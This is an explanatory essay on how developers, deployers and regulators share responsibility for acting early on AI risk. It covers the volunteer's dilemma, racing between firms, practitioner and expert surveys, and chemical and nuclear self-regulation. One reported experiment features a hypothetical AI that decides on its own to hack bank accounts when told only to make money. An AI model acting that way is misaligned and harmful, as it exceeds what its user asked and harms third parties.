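# How developers, firms and regulators divide responsibility for acting early on AI risk

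## Why each actor can wait for another

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do harm through accidents, misuse and slower effects on things like employment or public trust, and several parties can lower those risks in advance. Engineers can test a model, company leaders can delay or withhold it, businesses that build products on it can limit what those products do, and governments can write rules. *Early action* is any step, such as a delay, safeguard, warning or rule, that reduces a risk before the harm has occurred or before anyone has proved it. *Deferral* is leaving a step to another actor when one could take it oneself, whether or not the other actor has agreed to take it.

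Deferring to someone else is often harmless. An engineer who leaves a question of privacy law to the company's lawyers has probably done the right thing. Deferral becomes a problem when the lawyers don't know anyone is relying on them, have no power to act, or are waiting for a regulator. The regulator may in turn be waiting for the company to explain what its model can do, in which case everyone has a decent reason to wait and nobody acts.

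### Who can act at each stage

A model goes through roughly five stages. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, largely control the stages up to release. Deployers, the organisations that use or sell a system built on a model (often one made by another company), become involved after release.

| Stage | Who can act | What they know | What they can do |
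|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers and their managers | The purpose of a method, and little about its effects | Drop or redirect a project, study the hazard first |
| Training | Training teams, company leaders | Early test results that outsiders rarely see | Delay or stop the run, change the data, tighten security |
| Internal use | Staff who work with the model, company leaders, any outside assessors they admit | How the model behaves on real work inside the company | Restrict access, monitor the model, raise an alarm |
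| Release | Company leaders, and regulators where a law empowers them | Results of pre-release tests | Withhold the model, release it in steps, add safeguards |
| Deployment | Deployers, users, regulators, courts | Who uses the system, for what, and what goes wrong | Limit uses, report failures, withdraw the product, order changes |

Actors near the top of the table have the most power over the model, while those near the bottom know the most about its effects on people. Even actors that should know about these effects may not. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), a theoretical paper written at OpenAI, argues that customers cannot inspect a complex model for safety, just as they cannot inspect aviation software. It also argues that companies may be overconfident, because neural networks are hard to interpret and their failures are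 hard to predict, and that a regulator that cannot measure the risk will tend to be too strict or too lax.

The actors also hold different kinds of power. A developer can stop a training run, a legislature can ban one, and a large customer can refuse to buy. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book on the global governance of AI, attributes the difficulty with saying that "we" should act to this difference, and adds that those with power may have little incentive to use it towards a common end. Product managers and experts have given their own ratings of which actors *ought* to go first.

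### Three senses of "responsible"

People debating who is responsible for AI risk often conflate three things: a duty to act before harm occurs, an obligation to answer to someone for a decision, and blame or payment afterward.

The duty to act beforehand is close to what Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, call role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and the moral or legal duties that come with a position. They propose that a well-assigned duty should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the support available, and not clash with the person's other duties. Companies often fail the last test by telling an engineer both to ship on time and to make sure that the product is safe. *What's my role?* (2024), on AI in safety-critical systems, uses a list of simpler failures, in which a duty is unassigned, duplicated or not communicated. Duplication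 can leave a duty undone because two teams with the same job can each assume that the other is doing it.

Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines an accountable actor as one that must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions and pass judgement, and that may face consequences. The forum can be a board of directors, a parliament or a court. A company that publishes a safety report nobody can question has explained itself but is not accountable in this sense.

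Blame and liability are assigned only after harm has occurred. Porter and colleagues distinguish moral responsibility from legal liability, and both from being a cause of the event. They treat causation as necessary for both blame and liability, whereas *What's my role?* allows that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally, as employers sometimes are for their staff. On either view, liability can prompt a company to act early only if the company expects a court to trace the harm back to it and award damages large enough to matter. Askell and colleagues point out that after a catastrophe a company can pay no more than it has, so the worst outcomes may weigh too little in its decisions.

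### Many hands, and knowledge in pieces

It is hard to trace harm to one person in any large organisation. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole, and Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility. AI development has the same structure. One team picks the data, another trains the model, a third tests it, someone else sets the launch date, and a deployer in another country decides who can use it.

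Describing a failure more specifically removes some of the difficulty of assigning responsibility for it. In *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, Thompson (2014) gives the example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. No individual caused all the environmental damage, but it is much easier to find the people who skipped a usual precaution while drilling the well. He criticises the 9/11 Commission for refusing to look this closely. The commission complained in its report that no one had shared certain information or launched certain operations, but it did not identify who should have done either, so readers could not tell whose job needed to change.

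A closer description of what happened may not settle who was responsible, because the people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to fix it, while those with the power may not have known. Thompson proposes naming particular people in advance to oversee the organisation's structure, so that someone is answerable for a later failure. He concedes that, ironically, this adds more people, though with better-defined duties.

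Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, argues that the knowledge needed to recognize an ethical problem is split between people within software companies. A developer knows that a cache keeps users' data for 72 hours after they delete it, but sees this as a technical trade-off. A manager would see a privacy problem, but doesn't know about the cache. If the developer does make the connection and speaks up, colleagues may trust the remark about the code but discount the one about ethics. Gogoll also cites a 2023 finding by Widder and Nafus of direct deferral, in which engineers on modular systems pass ethical responsibility up or down the supply chain, or across to another team. Gogoll concludes that neither training, review boards nor reporting channels can close the gap alone. That seems too strong for a conceptual argument supported by a formal sketch, but the cache example shows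 how people can fail to act on a problem even when nobody is shirking.

### Too early to know, too late to change

The one respectable argument for waiting is that people learn more as they wait. But David Collingridge, a scholar of technology policy, pointed out in 1980 that while a technology is young, people can still control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, controlling it has become slow and expensive. This is known as the Collingridge dilemma, and it gives every actor an excuse to wait at every stage, first because the evidence is too thin and later because the technology is too entrenched.

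Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's remedies. These included keeping several technical options open, preferring decisions that people can correct, and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error, rather than trying to improve prediction. For AI, these remedies favour offering a model to a small group of users before everyone else, and count against publishing a model's files for anyone to download, since no one can recall them.

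The amount of harm caused by delay is less certain. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that in complex systems the harms from postponing a rule often multiply, while the burdens of acting early, such as requiring an extra safeguard after a worrying interim test, often just add up. It concludes that delay can be orders of magnitude more harmful than early action, and that regulators should act on incomplete information. The argument relies on AI's resemblance to other complex systems rather than on measured effects, and it works best for measures that are easy to undo. By contrast, *Architecture Without an Architect?* points out that some early attempts to regulate cyberspace overreached.

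### The volunteer's dilemma

Even when the information is good and several people know of the same dangerous flaw, it can go unreported, although one report would get it fixed. In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed the game that describes this situation. Each of $N$ actors decides separately whether to act. Anyone who acts loses $c$. If nobody acts, everyone loses $b$, which is larger than $c$. A single act prevents the whole of that loss for everyone.

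An actor does better by waiting if it expects someone else to step forward, since waiting avoids $c$, but better by acting if it expects no one else to, since $c$ is smaller than $b$. The game has $N$ efficient solutions, in each of which exactly one actor volunteers and the rest wait, but actors who cannot coordinate have no way to settle on one. If the actors are all alike, the solution that treats them alike is a mixed equilibrium, in which each waits with probability $q$ and none can gain by changing strategy alone.

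Finding $q$ takes one line. Acting costs $c$ for certain. Waiting costs $b$ only if all the other $N-1$ actors wait as well, which happens with probability $q^{N-1}$. In equilibrium the two expected losses are equal:

$$c = b\,q^{N-1}, \quad\text{so}\quad q = (c/b)^{1/(N-1)}$$

The chance that nobody moves is the chance that all $N$ wait:

$$q^N = (c/b)^{N/(N-1)}$$

Suppose the loss from reporting a flaw is a quarter of the loss each actor suffers if nobody reports it, so $c/b = 0.25$. With two actors, each waits 25% of the time and the flaw goes unreported in 6% of cases. With three, these figures rise to 50% and 12.5%, and with six, to 76% and 19%. As the group grows, a report becomes less likely, and the chance that nobody reports the flaw approaches 25%. Each actor's expected loss is still $c$, so waiting gains them nothing on average.

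Real people act more often than this model predicts. Diekmann (1993), in *Cooperation in an Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, gave 328 students in Mannheim the choice, with money at stake, and analysed the 301 who had understood the payoffs. When acting cost half the benefit, the predicted share of players who would wait was 50% in pairs and 84% in groups of five, but the observed shares were 39% and 72%. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, also found that individuals volunteer less in larger groups, though the theory was less accurate about how often nobody in a group volunteers. The percentages in the worked example are therefore best read as showing the direction of the incentive, not as forecasts.

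Diekmann was mainly interested in unequal players, for whom the mixed equilibrium makes absurd predictions. If three bystanders see someone drowning and only one can swim, it predicts that the non-swimmers are more likely than the swimmer to jump in. The students behaved more sensibly. In pairs where acting cost one player 10 and the other 50, against a benefit of 100, only 5% of the low-cost players waited, compared with 81% of the high-cost players. An obvious candidate nearly solves the problem, but the candidate has to be very obvious. When the costs were 40 and 50, a third of the lower-cost players waited if they had one partner, and 70% if they had four. Each of the ten versions of the game had only about thirty students, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gap between a third and 70% is large. This is awkward for companies where a dozen people have seen the same test result and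 any of them could report it at about the same risk to their career.

### The collective action problem

A company that slows down does not remove the risk, because its rivals may carry on and build the dangerous system anyway, perhaps a little later and with less care. Askell and colleagues describe this as a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if they all cooperated, yet each believes that it does better by defecting. Cooperating here means keeping up an acceptable level of investment in safety, and the companies can still compete over everything else.

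In a hypothetical example, two developers each earn 3 if both keep their safety standards and 1 if both cut them. If only one cuts them, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. A developer that assigns probability $p$ to its rival keeping its standards expects to earn $3p$ by keeping its own and $5p + (1-p)$, or $1 + 4p$, by cutting them. The second amount is always larger, so even a developer that fully trusts its rival to keep its standards would cut its own to earn 5 instead of 3.

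Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation likelier, and each corresponds to one number in the example:

- *High trust*: more confidence that others will cooperate (a higher $p$).
- *Shared upside*: a larger gain when everyone cooperates (the 3).
- *Low exposure*: a smaller loss for a company that cooperates alone (the 0).
- *Low advantage*: a smaller gain from exploiting others' restraint (the 5).
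- *Shared downside*: a worse result when everyone defects (the 1).

Suppose customers or regulators punish a developer that cuts standards alone, reducing its payoff from 5 to 2. The expected payoff from cutting standards is now $1 + p$, so a developer should be careful whenever $p$ is above one half. The choice now depends on how much it trusts the other developer to be careful. If a developer that is careful alone also received 1 instead of 0, any trust above zero would be enough.

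Askell and colleagues propose correcting false beliefs about rivals' intentions, doing safety research jointly, opening development to outside scrutiny, and rewarding high standards or penalising low ones. They suggest that drug companies do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear more of the cost of failure. They acknowledge that their model treats cooperation as all or nothing and assumes at least a moderate advantage for whoever develops the technology first, which AI may not offer. Cooperation is also easier when developers deal with each other repeatedly than in a single round.

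The argument is also convenient, because any company can say that it would slow down if the others did, and outsiders do not know enough about its incentives to tell whether that is true. Anthropic has cited the collective action problem in explaining its policy on pausing.

### Two problems, two remedies

Reporting a flaw is mostly a volunteer's dilemma. The remedy is to choose the volunteer beforehand, tell everyone who it is, and make reporting easy and safe for that person. Telling the whole staff that safety is everybody's job does nearly the opposite. The comparison is imperfect because one act is enough in the game, but a warning is not enough if managers are free to ignore it. Someone must therefore also have a duty to respond.

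Slowing a race is mostly a collective action problem, so a government makes a mistake if it asks one developer to set a good example. That developer would lose ground while its rivals continued. A rule or agreement can help if it binds the main competitors, lets each check on the others, and penalizes cheating enough to make it unattractive. A developer makes the opposite mistake if it waits for the whole industry to agree on reporting standards before reporting a known flaw, because its own report would have been enough.

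Real cases rarely come labelled, and the same company can face both problems in the same week. Four questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who had the information? A person who could not have known of a risk was not deferring.
2. Who could act, and would that actor's step have been enough alone?
3. To whom did they defer, and why? The other party may have accepted the task, or may never have heard of it.
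4. What followed if they did not act? Sometimes another actor stepped in, sometimes the harm occurred, and sometimes nothing happened, which does not prove that waiting was safe.

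## Where product managers and experts place responsibility

In a software company, colleagues often expect the product manager to settle questions about AI risk. Product managers set a product's priorities, divide the team's resources and get the product ready to ship. Earlier researchers described them as gatekeepers for AI ethics, because engineers said they had to convince the product manager before anything changed, and ethics staff spent much of their time negotiating with product managers for resources. But when Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) asked product managers themselves, in *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, many said they saw themselves as guardrails, people who uphold standards set by someone higher up. They believed that senior managers made the real decisions about ethics.

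Smith and colleagues interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, four-fifths of them in the technology industry. All 25 used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) in their daily work or were building it into products. The researchers then surveyed 303 people in product management, just over half of them in the United States. About half of the respondents were product managers in the strict sense, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing.

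The interviewees described their own conduct, and no one observed them at work. A large Californian technology company sent the interview invitation to its staff and partners, with a promise that it would not see the answers. Some interviewees recommended others. Google funded the research. People who accept such an invitation probably care more about responsible AI than their colleagues do, so ordinary practice may be worse than the answers suggest.

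### Trusting that another team has checked

Some interviewees, usually at larger and more specialised companies, linked their inaction to a belief that other teams were handling the matter. One, whom the researchers call Peter, described the many teams and the bureaucracy a product passes through before launch. "I guess I'm just trusting my colleagues have already approved this," he said.

This is reasonable to believe in a company with a compliance unit and several approval steps, but a product manager can see that someone approved a tool without knowing what they checked. A security team may have looked at how the tool stores data without considering whether it gives worse answers to some customers. Clear guidance for each product team would expose the gap, but interviewees said they had little. One, Jae, said many people don't know what to test or why they should. Jae also pointed out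 that promotions depend on shipping, so a manager who looks for a gap risks a delay and gets no reward for it.

For some risks, product managers were waiting for a team that could not have seen the problem either, because no one at their company had the necessary information. Many managers build on a model from another company, which may not disclose its training data or how it tuned the model's behaviour. Another interviewee, Jack, complained that he could not tell what biases had gone into the models he used.

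It is hard to say how common this kind of deferral is, because Smith and colleagues do not count the interviewees who described it and did not ask about it in their survey. On the survey's list of challenges, 17% of respondents chose the nearest option, a lack of clarity about expectations or relevance to one's role. By contrast, 77% said that it was unclear what responsible use looks like. (That 77% and the 27% who ticked "none" add up to more than 100%, so at least a dozen people must have ticked both.) Nor did anyone check whether Peter's colleagues had reviewed the tool, so his trust in them may have been well placed.

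### What managers did when they acted

About 80% of respondents reported at least one responsible practice. Smith and colleagues divide the practices into those one person can carry out alone and those that need money, training or approval from the organisation.

| Practice | Share reporting it | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting data privacy | 47% | One person |
| Taking training in responsible AI | 43% | The organisation |
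| Asking about a model's data or limits | 38% | One person |
| Documenting data and models | 31% | One person |
| Using methods that help explain a model's output | 30% | The organisation |
| Testing for bias | 30% | The organisation |
| Auditing the AI tools | 25% | The organisation |
| Adversarial testing (trying to make the system fail) | 14% | The organisation |

Individual managers took modest steps, such as checking whether a model's output made sense and keeping private data out of other companies' models. At one company, staff had to log every data request and its licence terms in a shared tool, and the approval number went into the product's record. This is better than Peter's arrangement because people can later look up what was approved. Smith and colleagues count delaying a launch as a collective action, but the survey did not list it as an option. There is therefore no figure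 for the early action that would matter most if a product were dangerous.

Respondents whose organisation had a generative AI policy, stated principles or committed leaders were more likely to report each of the eight practices. The largest association was between having a policy and adversarial testing, with an odds ratio of 14.4. Smith and colleagues describe this as making the practice fourteen times more likely, which overstates the difference because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. If 5% of respondents without a policy did adversarial testing, an odds ratio of 14.4 would mean that 43% of those with a policy did, a share between eight and nine times as high.

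That would still be a big difference, but a policy may not be its cause. A company that takes safety seriously is likely to both write a policy and pay for testing, and an employee who does the testing is more likely to know about the policy. The results for incentives are more informative about what individuals can do alone. Clear incentives were statistically significantly associated with every practice except protecting privacy and documenting data and models, both of which a manager can do without asking anyone.

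Smith and colleagues ask who ultimately decides if engineers think that product managers do and product managers think that their superiors do. They argue that companies should worry less about which person or team is responsible and more about creating collective responsibility. It is hard to see how this would have helped Peter, who already worked among many people who shared in the decision. They are more convincing when they warn that making product teams accountable without clear roles and incentives would reproduce the problem.

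### Developers' answers in 2021 and 2023

Developers were leaving responsibility to others before generative AI became popular. Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, interviewed six people at five companies. These developers had taken precautions, such as removing functions that made a system unpredictable, but they thought users were mainly responsible for staying safe. They also thought users would gain nothing from technical details, which is hard to reconcile with relying on users for safety. The respondent who worked on medical AI said that strict regulation led staff to think about ethics less, since the rules already covered it. Six people cannot represent an industry, but the last remark suggests that deferring to a regulator can be sensible when its rules already address the ethical issues.

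For *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans held 30 interviews with AI professionals in mid-2021 and 27 in mid-2023, after the release of ChatGPT. They found the participants through LinkedIn events about AI. The group included data scientists, engineers and researchers, as well as managers, consultants and a salesperson.

In 2021 Divya, a developer, said that responsibility did not lie with any specific group. She then suggested that only developers who knew the data pipeline could remove a system's bias, which comes close to making them responsible. Simon, who sold AI tools for customer service, said in the same year that people build on one another's work until nobody understands or is accountable for the whole. By 2023 he was saying that a computer is only as biased as the data people put into it, but he still had not said who should fix the data. Manish, a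 developer interviewed in 2023, disagreed with blaming the data and said that developers could not close their eyes to the problem.

Davood, also in 2023, saw no trade-off between ethics and profit, because customers would not use a model they could not trust. He was answering a question about trade-offs, not responsibility, but if he is right, the market is enough and nobody needs to step in. Askell and colleagues' point about customers who cannot inspect a model weakens this argument. Others wanted a regulator to act. In 2021 Marco, who held a senior post in AI policy, said that self-regulation would not be enough, and in 2023 Rebecca said she was disappointed that regulation still lagged behind.

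These quotations do not show a trend, because only 13 people took part in both rounds and Anthis and colleagues do not report how many held each view. A difference between the rounds could come from different participants rather than changed minds. They do report that blaming the data was the most common answer overall, and that participants consistently left hard trade-offs to other people and institutions. Even Marco described his job as informing the people who would choose. Erik was an exception. When a government offered his company a project to automate decisions on university scholarships, he blocked it and tried to persuade the government that the idea was bad, although the company stood to gain.

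### What 272 experts thought

While the practitioners described what they and their colleagues do, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) asked experts who ought to do it. It reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions several times without knowing who gave which answer. After each round, they see how the others voted and why, and can revise their ratings. The 272 participants came from universities, industry, government and civil society in 37 countries. They answered in September, October and November 2025, and 214 completed all three rounds.

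The 24 risks came from an existing catalogue and ranged from discrimination, fraud and unemployment to cyberattacks and AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. For each risk, they scored seven kinds of actor from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible).

Developers of general-purpose models received a median responsibility rating of 4 or 5 on nearly every risk. Governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) received 4 or 5 on most. Members of the public and others affected by AI they do not use received 2 or 3, although the experts rated them highly or extremely vulnerable to almost all the risks. One expert explained that these people lack the power to reduce the risks, and that holding them responsible could add to the harm.

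Saeri and colleagues note that in aviation and medicine, as in AI, the people in danger are often not the ones who must prevent the harm. In those two fields, mandatory standards, enforcement and liability give the responsible parties a reason to act. The researchers consider such mechanisms new or missing for AI.

The panel was not a random sample. Some experts nominated themselves, 79% came from Europe or North America, and people who specialise in a risk may worry about it more than others do. These sampling problems probably matter less for the ratings of responsibility than for the study's estimates of catastrophe. But more evidence cannot show that the ratings are right because, as Saeri and colleagues acknowledge, disagreement about who should be responsible is largely about values.

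### Whom the public blames

Members of the public also hold developers to a high standard, at least after something has gone wrong. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments in which British and American participants read a story about an AI system that hacks bank accounts, then rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

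When the user told the AI to hack the bank, the user scored 87 and the AI 47. When the user only asked it to make money quickly and the AI chose the method, the user's score fell to 50 and the AI's rose to 74. The fourth experiment, with 159 participants, added the developer. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the developer released it anyway to beat competitors. In the other, the developer had not tested it enough to find out.

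| Who received blame | User ordered the hack, developer ignored its tests | AI chose the hack, developer tested too little |
|---|---|---|
| User | 88 | 36 |
| AI system | 49 | 68 |
| Developer | 78 | 82 |

The developer received about as much blame for failing to look for a danger as for finding it and carrying on, and the difference between the two scores is not statistically significant. The user's instruction also changed between the versions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the developer's conduct. Still, the result is some evidence that avoiding tests would not protect a company's reputation.

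Adding the developer also reduced the blame on the user who had asked only for money, from 50 to 36, even though the new story said this user had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised. In the fifth experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model and a tool that carries out its plans, and the same user's score fell to 28. Participants could have given everyone 100, but they blamed the user less as the story gained more parts, much as Thompson's problem of many hands would suggest. None of the stories included a regulator, so the experiments do not show whether people would blame a government that had failed to act, or whether they would blame the developer less if a government were involved.

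### Two groups with primary responsibility

The experts' ratings rule out leaving the matter to users or the public, but they do not settle whether developers or governments should move first. The scores do not have to add up to a fixed total, so two actors can both be "primarily responsible" for the same risk. Medians can also hide disagreement. Suppose that five of ten experts give developers 5 and governments 3, while the other five do the reverse. Developers and governments would each have a median of 4, although every expert has a clear view of who should lead. A split this wide would fail Saeri and colleagues' test for consensus, which requires more than 60% of experts to choose the median itself. But the experts' written comments do differ. One expert wanted the emphasis on "upstream" actors, while another thought that governments had even more responsibility than private companies.

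Each score also combined whether an actor should lead, whether it has the skills and resources to help, and how much it contributes to the harm. A government might get a 4 because it has a duty to protect the public, and a developer might get a 4 because it built the dangerous system, so the scores don't show who should act now.

Who should act first depends on the risk. If a developer's own tests show that its model can break into banks, the developer knows first and can withhold the model without anyone's permission, so waiting for a law would be a poor excuse for not acting. A government has a stronger case for acting first on competition between developers, which is also one of the 24 risks, because it is a collective action problem. However, the government may need the developers' test results to write a rule, which could leave each side waiting for the other.

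Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, none may take it, and that the two highest-rated groups may weaken together. A developer under competitive pressure has a reason to lobby for looser rules or to offer self-regulation instead. The experts estimated that, without new safeguards, competitive dynamics and governance failure each had a 14% to 17% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years, which includes more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. These figures are averages of the panel's beliefs, not measured frequencies, but they suggest that the experts had limited confidence in the two groups they were relying on.

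Even a clear ruling that developers should act first would not solve Peter's problem. The experts rated types of organisation, so a 5 for "developer" could refer to the chief executive, the safety team or the product manager. Product managers at firms that build on someone else's model would mostly count as deployers, a group the experts gave moderate to high responsibility for many risks. To settle the order in which people should act, a survey would need to cover who should respond to a particular warning sign, by when, and who should take over if that person does nothing.

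## Self-regulation in the chemical and nuclear industries

Under *self-regulation*, an industry or company writes its own rules, applies them and checks its own compliance. An industry can use this approach to try to decide who should act first. AI companies' programmes are only a few years old, so their effect is hard to measure. The American nuclear and chemical industries started theirs in 1979 and 1989 respectively, each after a disaster, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

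The two industries had much the same motive for regulating themselves. Barnett and King (2008), in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, describe it as a shared reputation: when outsiders cannot tell a careful company from a careless one, an accident at one damages them all. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979, a leader of the nuclear industry's new programme called each plant operator "a hostage of each other licensee". Joseph Rees quotes the remark in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the standard history of that programme.

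### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of the American public viewed the chemical industry favourably, down from 30% in 1980. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. It had ten principles and six codes, on subjects such as pollution prevention and process safety, with over 100 management practices in all.

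The codes required companies to set up procedures but let them decide what results to aim for. A member had to keep reducing its waste, but it chose its own target and could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Each member graded its own progress once a year, the chief executive signed the form, and nobody outside the company had to check it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never expelled anyone when King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme worked.

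They used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database in which factories report how much of each listed chemical they release. Their sample covered 3,606 chemical facilities, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. Members numbered 130 of these companies in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The other companies were the comparison group.

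Some of the chemicals are thousands of times more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox gave each chemical $c$ a weight, $w_c$, equal to one divided by the size of spill that legally requires emergency action. The threshold is one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. If facility $i$ releases $e_{cit}$ pounds of chemical $c$ in year $t$, its weighted emissions are

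$$E_{it} = \sum_c w_c\, e_{cit}$$

They then estimated how much each facility would normally emit that year, given its size and branch of the industry, and scored it on how far its actual emissions were above or below the estimate. A company's score was the average for its facilities, with larger facilities counting for more. A company improved if its score fell from one year to the next. This method avoids making a company look careless merely because its branch of the industry pollutes heavily.

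Members improved more slowly than non-members. Weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but members cut theirs no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members began cutting theirs faster.

This does not show that joining made a company worse. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test is weak because it relies only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their releases more carefully than non-members did. They are more confident that the programme did not make its members improve faster.

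### Poor performers and missing sanctions

King and Lenox explain the result partly by *adverse selection*, in which a scheme attracts the least desirable participants. A company with a poor record has the most to gain from joining, because membership makes it look like the other members. Once it has joined and the pressure eases, it may also do less, which economists call *moral hazard*. King and Lenox compare the programme to a smoke screen, because outsiders can no longer see which companies need pressure.

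The evidence that poor performers were overrepresented in Responsible Care is stronger than the evidence that they joined to hide their records. Members polluted more in 1990 than comparable companies. But the association had applied the programme to all its existing members, so many of them had not joined to hide behind it. Companies that joined later resembled the existing members, and there was no sign that clean companies left to protect their reputations.

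There is clearer evidence that the association lacked sanctions. A member of its board described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

### What later studies found

Responsible Care seems to have done more for the chemical industry's reputation than for its emissions, as King and Lenox had worried it would. Barnett and King found that one company's accident harmed other companies more after a major industry crisis, but that this effect shrank once the programme began. While a fishing community has to protect the fish to protect its income, a trade association can protect its members' income by influencing public opinion.

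The programme may also have prevented accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%. When they matched members with similar non-members, the estimate fell to 0.66 accidents. Both methods found a benefit, but its size is quite uncertain. Membership may have helped because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and makes the news, while routine emissions mostly burden the neighbours.

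From 2005, Responsible Care required members to have outsiders certify their compliance. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) compared 821 member and non-member plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities over the same years. These results cannot exclude a small benefit, but they are disappointing for anyone who hopes that auditors will fix a weak code. If a code requires a management system, an auditor can confirm that the system exists even if emissions haven't changed.

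### How the nuclear programme works

The nuclear industry's programme was stronger. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) recounts that a presidential panel recommended it after Three Mile Island. The utilities that owned nuclear plants created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which inspects each plant with teams that often include people from other utilities. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, published after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, INPO was then visiting 66 sites every 24 months for five to six weeks at a time. After each inspection, the team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in an exit meeting, and INPO gives the plant an overall rating.

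INPO, which cannot fine a utility or close a plant, relies mostly on peer pressure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes two outside sources of leverage that it also has. One is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures. A utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium. The other is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can revoke a plant's licence.

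The safety record is the usual evidence that this works. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reports that every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO and that the country has had no nuclear accident since INPO was founded. But universal membership leaves no comparison group, so nobody can repeat King and Lenox's test. INPO may deserve the credit, or the NRC may, or serious accidents may just be rare. Individual cases show more clearly where the pressure came from.

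### Peach Bottom

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Philadelphia Electric Company to shut down Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant it ran in Pennsylvania, because control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a January 1988 letter to a committee of the company's board, and the company forwarded the letter to the NRC (Philadelphia Electric Company, 1988). The letter is one party's account, but the company's covering note disputed none of the events and accepted full responsibility.

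INPO had known about problems at the plant for more than two years. In December 1984 its inspectors found declining performance and told the chief executive and the chief operating officer of their concerns about standards, accountability and "culture". Their notes said that unwillingness to confront poor work was widespread among managers. A year later INPO gave the plant its lowest rating. The executives were defensive, so Pate wrote to the chief executive, and in April 1986 he met both men privately. The *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, quotes Pate telling the chief executive that performance would not improve "until you personally acknowledge the need".

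The NRC also pressed the company. It criticised the plant's management in a June 1986 report, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. The company produced improvement plans, and INPO's next rating was one step higher.

None of these people seem to have known about the sleeping, although it was common knowledge inside the plant. The NRC (1988) later told Congress that shift supervisors and managers in the operations department had known. In late 1986 the company had put six engineers from General Electric on the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers told management what they saw, and when that achieved nothing they went to the NRC. The five-week inspections had correctly diagnosed a failing organisation, but people who were there every night found the sleeping that led to the plant's closure.

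Even the shutdown did not change the executives' minds at first. They blamed the operators, and that September the NRC's chairman publicly rebuked the executives. In October the chief executive asked INPO's team why it was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganised. In December INPO asked to see the company's internal investigation and, after strong resistance, eventually got access. The investigation's interviews included a report that everyone in the control room had been asleep at once, and other reports of video games and rubber-band fights.

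In his January letter, Pate bypassed the chief executive and told the board committee that the company had punished plant staff while holding nobody at headquarters accountable. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leadership. By the end of the month the company was looking for an outsider to run its nuclear operations. Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO orchestrated the firing of a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damning information to the NRC. If he means Peach Bottom, "leaking" is not quite right, because the company itself gave the NRC the letter at Pate's request.

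The NRC allowed a restart in 1989. By then, the shutdown had cost the company about $250 million, including its share of a record fine, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

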